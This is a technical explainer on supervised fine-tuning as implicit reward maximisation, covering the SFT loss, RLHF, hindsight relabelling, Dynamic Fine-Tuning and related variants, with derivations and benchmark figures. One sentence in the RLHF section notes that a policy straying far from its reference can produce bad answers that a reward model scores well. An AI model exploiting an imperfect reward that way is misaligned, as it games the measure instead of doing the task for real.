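# Hindsight relabelling and demonstration data as implicit reward signals in supervised fine-tuning

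## What are demonstrations, rewards and hindsight relabelling?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the answers the model should give. SFT has no explicit reward, which is a number that grades how good an answer is. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

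Demonstrations can carry an implicit reward, because whoever wrote or selected them preferred those answers to others. A developer can also add feedback explicitly, by looking at a finished answer and rewriting the instruction to fit it. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling and first developed it for robots.

### Demonstrations and the SFT loss

A pretrained model continues text, so it often doesn't answer the question in a prompt. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook on training from human feedback, *The RLHF Book*, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France. A pretrained model may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, while a model trained with SFT answers that it is Paris.

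The demonstrations come from people or other models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built a demonstration set of some 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Later sets are much larger. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 starts with about a million examples. Models such as GPT-4o generated most of them.

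Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability π(y | x) that a model gives to a whole answer y after a prompt x is the product of the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens in turn. The SFT loss is

L(π) = − average of log π(y | x) over all demonstrations (x, y)

and training adjusts the model's parameters to make L smaller. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token makes its own contribution. Suppose the demonstrated answer about France has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and a marker that ends the answer. With made-up probabilities and natural logarithms, the calculation looks like this:

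| Token | Probability before training | −log | Probability after training | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Full stop | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| End marker | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole answer | 0.36 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

This answer's share of the loss falls from 1.02 to 0.38. Averaging the same quantity over every demonstration gives L.

Pretraining applies the same loss to every token. In SFT, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, which the RLHF Book calls prompt masking. The model therefore learns to write answers given instructions, but not to write the instructions. This matters for hindsight relabelling, which changes the instruction but not the answer.

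The formula has no term for quality, so a careless demonstration counts as much as a careful one. Answers outside the data lose probability only because all the probabilities must sum to one. A low loss also does not guarantee a good model. Ouyang and colleagues found that their SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the data, judging by the loss on held-out demonstrations. They still trained for 16 passes because more training improved people's ratings of the answers.

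### Policies, rewards and preference pairs

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy whose action can be treated as either the next token or the whole answer. A reward r(x, y) is a number for how good answer y is to prompt x. A formula for helpfulness is hard to write, so developers tend to learn the reward from preference pairs, which each consist of two answers to one prompt and a judgement of which is better.

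Ouyang and colleagues set out the procedure that became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first ran SFT on the contractors' demonstrations. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs per prompt, and the team trained a separate reward model to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these predictions, which allowed the team to set the average score of the human demonstrations to zero.

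In the last step, reinforcement learning trained the SFT model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in pretraining text, the quantity it maximises is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the answers y come from the policy π itself. The reference model π_ref is a fixed earlier model, here the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

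KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all answers y of P(y) × log [P(y) / Q(y)]

If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in this example gives 0.51.

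Developers use the penalty because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that strays far enough can produce bad answers that score well. However, Lambert points out in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture accompanying the textbook, that the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models, omit the penalty.

SFT and reinforcement learning also differ in where their answers come from. On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained. Strictly, they must come from its current version, but the RLHF Book's *Definitions* records a looser usage that includes answers from a recent saved version. Demonstrations from a contractor or another company's model are off-policy in either sense.

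### Copying an expert, or inferring what the expert wants

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process with no built-in reward. The state is the text so far, and each action is a token added to the end of it. Robotics researchers had long faced the same problem with tasks such as driving, which people find easier to demonstrate than to score, and they developed two ways of learning from an expert's recorded behaviour.

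Behaviour cloning copies the expert directly. The learner receives pairs of a state and the expert's action in that state, and supervised training raises the probability of those actions. ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988, learned from human drivers this way. When the actions are tokens, maximising their probability is the same as minimising the SFT loss, so Sun and van der Schaar classify SFT as behaviour cloning.

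The known weakness of cloning is that errors can compound. The learner has practised only in states that the expert reached, so one mistake takes it to an unfamiliar state, where another is more likely. If the learner errs at a rate ε on the expert's states, the worst-case number of mistakes over T steps grows as T²ε. When an expert can also label the states that the learner reaches, growth slows to Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, those expressions come to 10 and 0.1. These are worst cases, and a language model often recovers after writing one odd token.

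Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, choosing one under which that behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. A driving policy trained by behavioural cloning copies the steering angle the expert chose at a given bend. An IRL method might instead infer that the expert values staying in lane and avoiding collisions, and a policy trained on that reward could handle a road the expert never drove. Most IRL methods alternate between finding a good policy for the current estimate of the reward and revising that estimate to better explain the expert's behaviour.

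The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour optimal. Any method that returns a single reward must therefore make further assumptions, and the reward is only as good as those assumptions. A learned reward is useful because it can grade answers that no expert gave, and a developer can use it to discard poor answers before a user sees them. For a language model, one candidate reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the fine-tuned model's probability for an answer and the reference model's.

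### Hindsight relabelling

Demonstrations record successful attempts, but most attempts at a hard task fail, and a learner rewarded only for success may learn nothing from the failures. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to use them. It gives the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have gone in if the net had been further to the right.

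In hindsight relabelling, the policy receives a goal along with the current state. Suppose a robot arm has to push a box to a target and leaves it 20 centimetres away. The reward is −1 at each step while the box is off target and 0 once it is there, so every step of this attempt earns −1. The algorithm stores the attempt with its original goal. It then stores a second copy with the box's final position as the goal and recalculates the rewards, which makes the second copy a success. This substitution is valid because the goal affects what the arm does but not the physics, so the same movements would have put the box in the same place whatever the goal.

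In a toy task where the learner flips bits one at a time to match a target string, a standard algorithm solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. In simulation, a robot arm had to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and place it. The team's reinforcement learning algorithm solved none of these tasks without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it. The pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials on a physical robot, then in all five after the team retrained it with noise in the observed positions.

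Substitute goals worked best when the arm had reached them later in the same attempt, and worst when they were drawn at random from the whole of training. Andrychowicz and colleagues also kept the original goals in the training data, and performance dropped when relabelled copies far outnumbered them.

Hindsight relabelling carries over to language if the instruction is treated as the goal. For example, a wrong answer to "solve this problem" is a right answer to "give a wrong solution to this problem". *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2023) bases a training method on almost exactly that substitution. The new instruction and the original answer form an ordinary demonstration, so the usual SFT loss applies. Hindsight experience replay still needs a reward function and a reinforcement learning algorithm, but the language version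 can do without both because the feedback is now in the prompt. It does need an outside check on correctness. A simulator can report where a box stopped, but an answer to a sum doesn't show whether it is correct, so it must be checked by a person, against an answer key or by another model.

*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) shows that relabelling an attempt with the state it reached amounts to IRL with a reward of zero for finishing at the goal and minus infinity for finishing anywhere else. Under that reward, the attempt is optimal only if the goal is the state where it ended. The paper adds that people rarely care about this kind of reward, which is a reason for caution when the "goal" is a sentence about quality.

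SFT therefore raises two questions. The first is which reward demonstrations imply, since many rewards fit the same behaviour. The second is how feedback on a finished answer becomes part of an instruction that a model can learn from.

### What "alignment quality" can mean

Whether either kind of reward improves a model depends on the measure, and studies use "alignment" to refer to several. It can mean that a model follows instructions, that judges prefer its answers to a rival's, that it avoids harm, or that it is honest. Ouyang and colleagues wanted helpful, honest and harmless models but had trouble measuring the last two. Measuring honesty would require comparing a model's answers with its beliefs, which they could not do, so they measured whether its statements were true. They stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because that required too much guessing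 about how someone would use it, and asked narrower questions, such as whether it denigrated a protected group. The results varied by measure. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and on tasks with a fixed source text the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for respect, but two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. The preferences came from a few dozen contractors following the researchers' instructions, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also present their method as a way to align models, but they measure correct answers on 12 reasoning tasks.

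## In what sense does supervised fine-tuning already maximise a reward?

SFT maximises a reward if reproducing the demonstration counts as success. If an answer earns 1 when it matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, the model's expected reward on a prompt is its probability of writing the demonstrated answer. SFT raises the logarithm of that probability. Using the logarithm gives more weight to demonstrations to which the model assigns a low probability, and researchers disagree about whether this helps or harms.

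Another argument applies to filtered demonstrations, such as a set containing only correct solutions. SFT on these raises a lower bound on the share of the model's own answers that would pass the filter. Both arguments have led to versions of SFT that weight some tokens or answers more heavily than others.

### SFT as a policy gradient

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and the gradient, written ∇, gives the direction and size of each step. Reinforcement learning follows the policy gradient, which is the gradient of the expected reward J:

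∇J = average of r(x, y) × ∇log π(y | x)

where the answers y come from the policy itself. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the SFT step in this form. For a prompt x with one demonstration y*, the derivation has four steps:

1. The SFT step is ∇log π(y* | x). Computing it requires no sampling.
2. The same step is a sum over every possible answer y of 1[y = y*] × ∇log π(y | x). The term 1[y = y*] equals 1 for the demonstration and 0 for any other answer.
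3. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y | x) leaves the sum unchanged. It becomes the sum of π(y | x) × (1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) × ∇log π(y | x).
4. A sum weighted by π(y | x) is an average over answers that the policy samples. The SFT step therefore equals the average of 1[y = y*] × (1 / π(y | x)) × ∇log π(y | x).

The result is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact match and an extra weight of 1/π. Wu and colleagues blame this weight for SFT's tendency to memorise its data. When the model gives the demonstration a low probability, the weight is very large, which they argue makes gradients excessive and training unstable. Later papers, including *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), give the same explanation.

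### Is the 1/π weight a defect?

The algebra is correct, but the weight cancels out the probability of sampling the answer. Suppose the model gives the demonstration a probability of 0.01. A learner that sampled its own answers would produce the demonstration about once in 100 attempts and multiply the step for that sample by 100. Its average step would be 0.01 × 100 = 1 times ∇log π(y* | x), which is the ordinary SFT step. If the probability were one in a million, the weight would be a million and the product would still be 1. Such rare, heavily weighted samples would make training noisy, but SFT avoids this noise because it trains on the demonstration directly instead of sampling answers.

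The weight is large only relative to the gradient of expected reward. Without the weight, the average step in this example would be 100 times smaller, so whether SFT has a flaw depends on whether the smaller step is better.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, give a reason to prefer the larger one. They point out that the policy gradient nearly vanishes for good answers to which the model assigns low probability, so the model takes a long time to learn them. To avoid this, their algorithm, which trains on both good and bad answers, keeps the full SFT step for the good ones. When they compare methods, they credit SFT with low variance and fast learning, nearly the opposite of Wu and colleagues' diagnosis.

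The choice also affects what a fully trained model does when demonstrations disagree. Suppose 70 of 100 contractors answer a question with A and 30 with B. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, and that model matches a randomly chosen contractor 58% of the time. A model that always answers A matches 70% of the time, so its expected reward is higher, but it never gives B, which may also be valid.

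If each prompt has only one demonstration, both objectives are highest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. *InfoSFT* (2026) treats this as a cause of overfitting, because experts may rarely give that answer even if it is correct.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues removed the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives the token. They call the method Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). For one demonstration, with p_t the probability of its t-th token given the prompt and the earlier tokens, the loss is

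DFT loss = − sum over tokens of sg(p_t) × log p_t

The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. The gradient of log p is ∇p / p, so multiplying it by p gives ∇p. DFT therefore maximises the probability of each demonstrated token, whereas SFT maximises its log probability.

The difference is easiest to see in the logit, the raw score that a model computes for each token before converting the scores to probabilities. SFT pulls the demonstrated token's own logit upwards with a strength of 1 − p, and DFT with a strength of p(1 − p):

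| Token's probability | Pull under SFT | Pull under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

SFT's gradient on the target token's logit is about ten times as large when the token has probability 0.01 as when it has probability 0.9. With DFT, the gradient is instead about nine times as large at 0.9 as at 0.01. The size of SFT's gradient on the logit also never exceeds 1, however unlikely the token, so it doesn't grow without bound as 1/π does.

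The derivation concerned whole answers, but DFT weights each token separately. Wu and colleagues also tried weighting each demonstration by the probability of the whole answer, as the derivation implies. These probabilities were so small that the model learned almost nothing, and its average score went from 15.92% before training to 15.75% after. Weighting each token works much better, but it maximises a different reward. This reward is given for each token that matches the demonstration, with all the earlier tokens taken from the demonstration.

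### What the DFT experiments found

Wu and colleagues trained five models with up to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems from NuminaMath-CoT. They tested each model on five sets of mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over 16 runs. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.92% before training, 18.01% after SFT and 31.58% after DFT. On olympiad problems, SFT lowered this model's score from 15.88% to 12.63%, while DFT raised it to 27.08%. The other four models also averaged higher with DFT than with SFT, though LLaMA-3.2-3B averaged only 4.65% with DFT.

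These mathematics scores do not measure whether a model follows instructions, tells the truth or avoids harm. The team also found gains outside mathematics, mainly in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2% before training, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT.

Better data helped plain SFT almost as much as the new loss did. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 45,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, after removing those that an automatic checker marked wrong. With this data, SFT reached 29.16% and DFT reached 38.19%.

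In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that DFT beat SFT by only about 3 points on average, compared with more than 13 in the original experiment. They trained the same Qwen model on 100,000 NuminaMath examples and used six mathematics tests, two of which Wu and colleagues had also used. The different tests may explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues also sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which keeps all of the model's randomness, and this may have contributed. A model that concentrates its probability on fewer tokens makes fewer random slips at this setting, even if its reasoning is no better.

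DFT does concentrate probability in this way. *PriFT* (2026) tracked the tokens of one training example and found that DFT quickly pushed many of the likely ones towards a probability of 1, while many unlikely ones stayed near 0. Likely tokens receive larger updates, which make them more likely and so increase their next update. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically and shows DFT placing nearly all the probability on the top-ranked token.

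### When ignoring unlikely tokens does harm

An unlikely token can be a typing error, an arbitrary choice of wording, or a fact the demonstration is meant to teach. If a model gives the correct name in an answer a probability of 0.001, the gradient on that name's logit has a magnitude of 0.999 under SFT and about 0.001 under DFT, so DFT barely trains the model to produce the name. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) raises this objection for biomedical text, where the tokens a model finds unlikely may carry most of the content.

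Wu and colleagues saw the effect on Natural Questions, a set of real users' factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. Accuracy was 31.24% before fine-tuning, 36.62% after SFT and 30.14% after DFT. They concluded that DFT reinforces answers to which the model already gives high probability, and recommended ordinary SFT for teaching facts. In the mathematics data, by contrast, the tokens that DFT left least likely were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let", which a model doesn't have to copy exactly.

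The same arithmetic applies to demonstrations meant to change a model's behaviour. If a model rarely refuses a certain kind of request, the opening words of a demonstrated refusal will be unlikely, and the model will learn them slowly under DFT. Wu and colleagues did not test this case, but it matters for any attempt to use DFT for alignment.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares the SFT loss with several losses that give unlikely tokens less weight, including −p, which has the same gradient as DFT. It is the broadest comparison, covering 8 models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. The alternative losses consistently performed better where the pretrained model was already strong in the domain. The SFT loss performed better where the model was weak, and neither was reliably better in between. DFT's mathematics results fit this pattern, since its largest gains came from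 models already specialised in mathematics.

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) used synthetic data to control the difficulty and number of examples. DFT had a smaller gap than SFT between performance on training data and on new data, and it could beat SFT when there were too few examples for their difficulty. But it was less able to fit very complex data.

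### SFT on filtered data as a lower bound

The exact-match reward gives no credit to a correct answer in different words. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, work with a more useful reward. They assume that some source has written many answers and that a filter has kept the successful ones. The source, written μ here, can be a person or a model. The reward R(y) is 1 if answer y would pass the filter and 0 if not, so J is now the share of the model's own answers that would pass. For one prompt, the argument goes as follows:

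1. By definition, J is the average of R(y) over answers from the policy π.
2. The data come from μ, so each answer needs a correction. J equals the average over answers from μ of u × R(y), where u = π(y | x) / μ(y | x). This requires that μ can produce every answer that π can.
3. For every positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Replacing u gives J ≥ average over answers from μ of (1 + log π(y | x) − log μ(y | x)) × R(y).
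4. Only log π(y | x) changes during training, and R(y) removes the failures. Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is the share of μ's answers that pass the filter, multiplied by the average of log π(y | x) over those that passed.

Minimising the SFT loss on the filtered data maximises that last average, which also maximises J's lower bound. Qin and Springenberg trace this connection to work dating back to 1997 on reward-weighted regression, an older reinforcement learning method.

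All the information about reward comes from the filter. If every answer from μ passes, then J is already 1 for any policy that meets the condition in step 2. The bound becomes 1 − KL(μ ‖ π), so SFT only copies the source. One can treat a contractor's answers as filtered, on the grounds that the contractor discarded worse drafts, but the reward is then whatever the contractor preferred.

### Why the bound loosens

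The inequality u ≥ 1 + log u is exact only at u = 1, where the policy and the source give an answer the same probability. If training starts from the source model, the bound is exact at first, then loosens as SFT makes successful answers more likely and others less likely. The right-hand side is 1.69 at u = 2, 3.30 at u = 10 and −1.30 at u = 0.1. The bound can therefore, as the policy improves, understate its performance by a growing amount.

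Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with a machine with two arms. The left arm pays out half the time and the right arm always does. The source pulls each arm equally often and succeeds 75% of the time. Two thirds of the successful pulls are on the right, so a policy trained on them with SFT pulls right two thirds of the time. Its success rate is 5/6, or 83%, while the best policy always pulls right and never fails.

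SFT stops there because that is where the bound is highest. The bound starts at 0.75, equal to the true success rate, and reaches its maximum of about 0.79 at the SFT policy. It is minus infinity for the policy that always pulls right, because that policy gives zero probability to the successful left pulls in the data. SFT cannot learn that the left arm often failed, because the filter removed those failures.

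### Importance-weighted SFT

Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound by giving each filtered answer a weight of q / μ, where q is a distribution the developer chooses. The new bound depends on the ratio π / q, so it becomes exact as q approaches the current policy. In the two-armed example, a policy that already favours the right arm gives more weight to successful right pulls, which makes it favour that arm even more until it pulls only that arm. This is the best policy in the example, but when several answers are good, the same process could settle on one and abandon the others.

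If q is the current policy, the update is the policy gradient with a correction for off-policy data. Le Roux and colleagues describe that update as noisy and learning with it as slow. To limit the noise, Qin and Springenberg let q lag behind the policy and cap or smooth the importance weights.

For their main test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 selected reasoning examples. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition for strong school students, iw-SFT scored 66.7% and SFT on the same data scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, iw-SFT scored 64.1% and SFT scored 60.6%. Their scores on MATH-500 were nearly equal.

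The experiment also departs from the theory, in which the weights are calculated from the probabilities of the model that wrote the examples. Qin and Springenberg did not have access to that model, so they used the untrained Qwen model instead. Qwen's probabilities do not give a valid bound for data from another source, so the language-model scores do not test the tighter bound.

When Wu and colleagues compared iw-SFT with DFT on five models, DFT had the higher average on four, and iw-SFT had the higher average on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (39.60% against 37.15%). On LLaMA-3.2-3B, iw-SFT scored below ordinary SFT (2.26% against 3.24%). *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which limits policy updates, also reports beating iw-SFT. These comparisons are not neutral, since each team tested its own method.

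### Anchored SFT

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that DFT, in its whole-answer form, corresponds to one choice of q. They prove that this choice gives a tighter bound than SFT whenever the model's probabilities differ between demonstrations. But the weights increasingly favour demonstrations that the model already finds likely, and nothing keeps the policy near its starting point. Their remedy, Anchored SFT (ASFT), adds a KL penalty:

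ASFT loss = DFT loss + λ × KL(π_base ‖ π)

Here π_base is the model before fine-tuning, and λ = 0.05 is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is largest when the fine-tuned model gives very low probability to tokens to which π_base gives high probability. The penalty used in RLHF has the two distributions in the opposite order.

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest training sets:

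| Method | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 | Maths, 10,000 | Maths, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.38 | 31.38 | 12.61 | 12.61 |
| SFT | 33.37 | 35.71 | 16.73 | 19.15 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 30.95 | 31.85 | 16.79 | 19.22 |
| DFT | 29.19 | 38.06 | 27.77 | 26.04 |
| ASFT | 42.03 | 39.98 | 28.75 | 30.50 |

On the small medical set, DFT left the model worse than before training, as it did on Natural Questions. With ten times the data, DFT beat SFT, so a model can learn new knowledge through DFT given enough examples. The penalty did little to improve ordinary SFT and removed most of its medical gains. ASFT's advantage must therefore come from combining the penalty with DFT's weights.

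That advantage does not hold everywhere. Gan and colleagues found that ASFT beat SFT on all six of their mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but lost on five of the six with the 1.5-billion-parameter version and on all six with DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct. They were testing ASFT as a rival to their own method, but had no obvious reason to favour SFT over it.

### Variants from 2026

Several newer methods keep DFT's idea of weighting tokens but choose the weights differently. *PriFT* takes them from the pretrained model, so a token's weight does not grow as training makes the token more likely. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) compares the logit of the demonstrated token with that of its strongest competitor. It gives the most weight to tokens where the gap is moderate, and less to tokens the model already predicts well or considers very unlikely. Tokens that state a new fact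 may therefore still get little weight.

Gan and colleagues' Group Fine-Tuning (GFT) adds an explicit reward. For each question, it collects eight answers: the demonstration, three from a larger model and four from the model being trained. It scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, so that training favours answers that score above the average. Tokens below a set probability get DFT's weight, and the others get the full SFT weight.

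On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GFT averaged about 55% across the six mathematics tests, compared with 50% for DFT, 49% for GRPO (a standard reinforcement learning method) and 47% for SFT. GFT used 10,000 questions with eight answers each, while SFT and DFT used 100,000 demonstrations. Without the larger model's answers, GFT still averaged about 53%.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to questions the model cannot yet solve. Reinforcement learning often subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, so a correct answer counts for more when success is rare. If the model solves a question with probability s, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 − s, and the method multiplies the SFT loss on the demonstration by this advantage. It estimates s from two sampled answers, so the weight is 1, 0.5 or 0. A question the model solves half the time gets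 a weight of 0 in a quarter of cases.

Wen and colleagues call this a "surrogate" and state that it is not an algebraic identity. Their derivation starts from the policy gradient and replaces the model's chance of finding a correct answer with 1, because the demonstration supplies a correct answer. But it keeps the model's real success rate in the weight. Like GFT, the method needs a way to check answers, so it uses more information than the demonstrations contain.

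They trained three small Qwen3 models on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions. On MATH-500, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% before training, 52.2% after SFT and 57.4% with the new weights. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 25.8%, 17.2% and 26.3%. For this model, most of the new weights' gain over SFT came from avoiding the drop in accuracy that SFT caused. GRPO, with eight sampled answers per question, scored higher on both tests, at 59.4% and 28.8%.

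## What reward can be recovered from demonstrations?

Recovering a particular reward from demonstrations requires an assumption about how the expert chose the answers. The usual assumption is that the expert follows the optimal policy for the RLHF objective. The reward is then β times the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's probability for an answer and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. SFT produces a model that approximates the expert, so anyone with the SFT model and the reference model can estimate this reward without further training.

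Three papers from 2025 argue on this basis that SFT, or even pretraining, learns a reward. Most of their algebra is sound, but their proofs do not show that the reward is good, and the evidence on how well it ranks answers is mixed.

### The log-ratio reward

The RLHF objective is the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). For a single prompt, the best policy follows in four steps:

1. Define a candidate policy π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z. Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.
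2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.
3. Substituting this expression for r into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).
4. Only the KL divergence depends on π. It is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

The formula in step 2 recovers the reward from the policy. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare the rewards of two answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, relies on this cancellation to train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

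Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 0.5:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(r/β) | Best policy's probability | β × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.41 |

The values in the last column differ by 1, as the original rewards do. Adding β log Z (0.41 here) to each would restore the rewards of 1 and 0, but Z depends on the unknown reward, so it can't be computed from the two models alone.

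Even the gap depends on β and the reference model, which the demonstrations do not determine. Doubling β doubles the gap. With the same expert, the gap would be only 0.31 if the reference model had given each answer a probability of 0.5, and −0.39 if it had given A 0.8 and B 0.2. In the second case, B would count as the better answer.

The formula also assigns a reward to any model. A model fine-tuned on insults is the best policy for its own log-ratio reward, just as a model fine-tuned on careful answers is for its own. The reward is therefore useful only if the expert's choices reflect quality. If more contractors write answer A than answer B, using the formula means treating that difference as evidence about quality, though the two answers may be equally good.

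### Which token deserves the credit?

A reward for a whole answer can be split among its tokens in many ways. Let F(s) be any function of the text so far, with F = 0 for a finished answer. Potential-based shaping changes the reward for each token to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + F(s′) − F(s)

where a is the token added to text s, and s′ is the resulting text. When the rewards for an answer are added up, every intermediate F appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only −F(prompt) remains. All answers to the prompt shift by the same amount, so the best policy is unchanged.

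For example, suppose the three tokens of an answer earn 0, 0 and 1. If F is 0 at the prompt and 1 after each of the first two tokens, the shaped rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The credit moves from the last token to the first, but the total is still 1. Demonstrations provide no evidence for one set of rewards over the other, because an expert would behave the same way under both. Any method that labels individual tokens as good or bad must therefore rely on something besides the demonstrations to choose between them.

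### Deriving SFT from total-variation matching

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives SFT from the problem of matching the expert's distribution. The derivation starts with f-divergences, a family of distances between distributions. Each one averages f(π(y) / π_E(y)) over answers y from the expert π_E, where π is the model and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Total variation is the f-divergence with f(u) = ½|u − 1|. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.4 apart.

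For whole answers, the derivation goes as follows:

1. The aim is to minimise the divergence from the expert plus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).
2. The convex conjugate of f is f*(t) = max over u of [ut − f(u)]. It allows f(u) to be rewritten as the maximum over t of ut − f*(t). Setting t = −r introduces a reward.
3. The task is now to find the reward that minimises the average of f*(−r) over demonstrations, plus the best achievable value of the RLHF objective. That value is β log Z.
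4. Wang and colleagues take f*(t) = t for total variation. The quantity to minimise becomes β log Z minus the average reward of the demonstrations.
5. By the log-ratio formula, this is −β times the average of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] over demonstrations. The reference model is fixed, so minimising it means maximising the average of log π(y), as SFT does.

Step 4 is wrong as stated, because the conjugate of total variation equals t only between −½ and ½. Above ½, ut − ½|u − 1| grows without limit as u increases, so the conjugate is infinite. *f-GAN* (2016), a paper on training image generators with f-divergences, accordingly gives the optimal t for total variation as either −½ or ½. Wang and colleagues restrict t to this range in their general proof but drop the restriction when they derive SFT.

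With the restriction, the rewards of two answers to the same prompt can differ by at most 1. If β = 1, training can change the relative odds of the two answers by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. SFT has no such limit. For example, moving the answers' probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) changes the odds ninefold.

The derivation does work if it instead starts with f*(t) = t and lets t take any value. The maximum of ut − t is then zero when u = 1 and infinite otherwise, so the "divergence" is a requirement to match the expert exactly. SFT follows from exact matching, which is close to its usual description as imitation, and the derivation doesn't use total variation.

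This also explains why the KL penalty disappears. If only one policy is allowed, a penalty cannot change which policy is chosen. Wang and colleagues notice that the penalty has no effect on SFT's gradient, so they recommend smaller learning rates.

### SFT as inverse soft Q-learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, reach SFT by another route and obtain a reward for each token. They build on *IQ-Learn* (2021), an inverse reinforcement learning method that works with a function Q instead of the reward itself. Q(s, a) is the reward for token a plus the value of the text that results. The value V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all possible tokens, and the policy is

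log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

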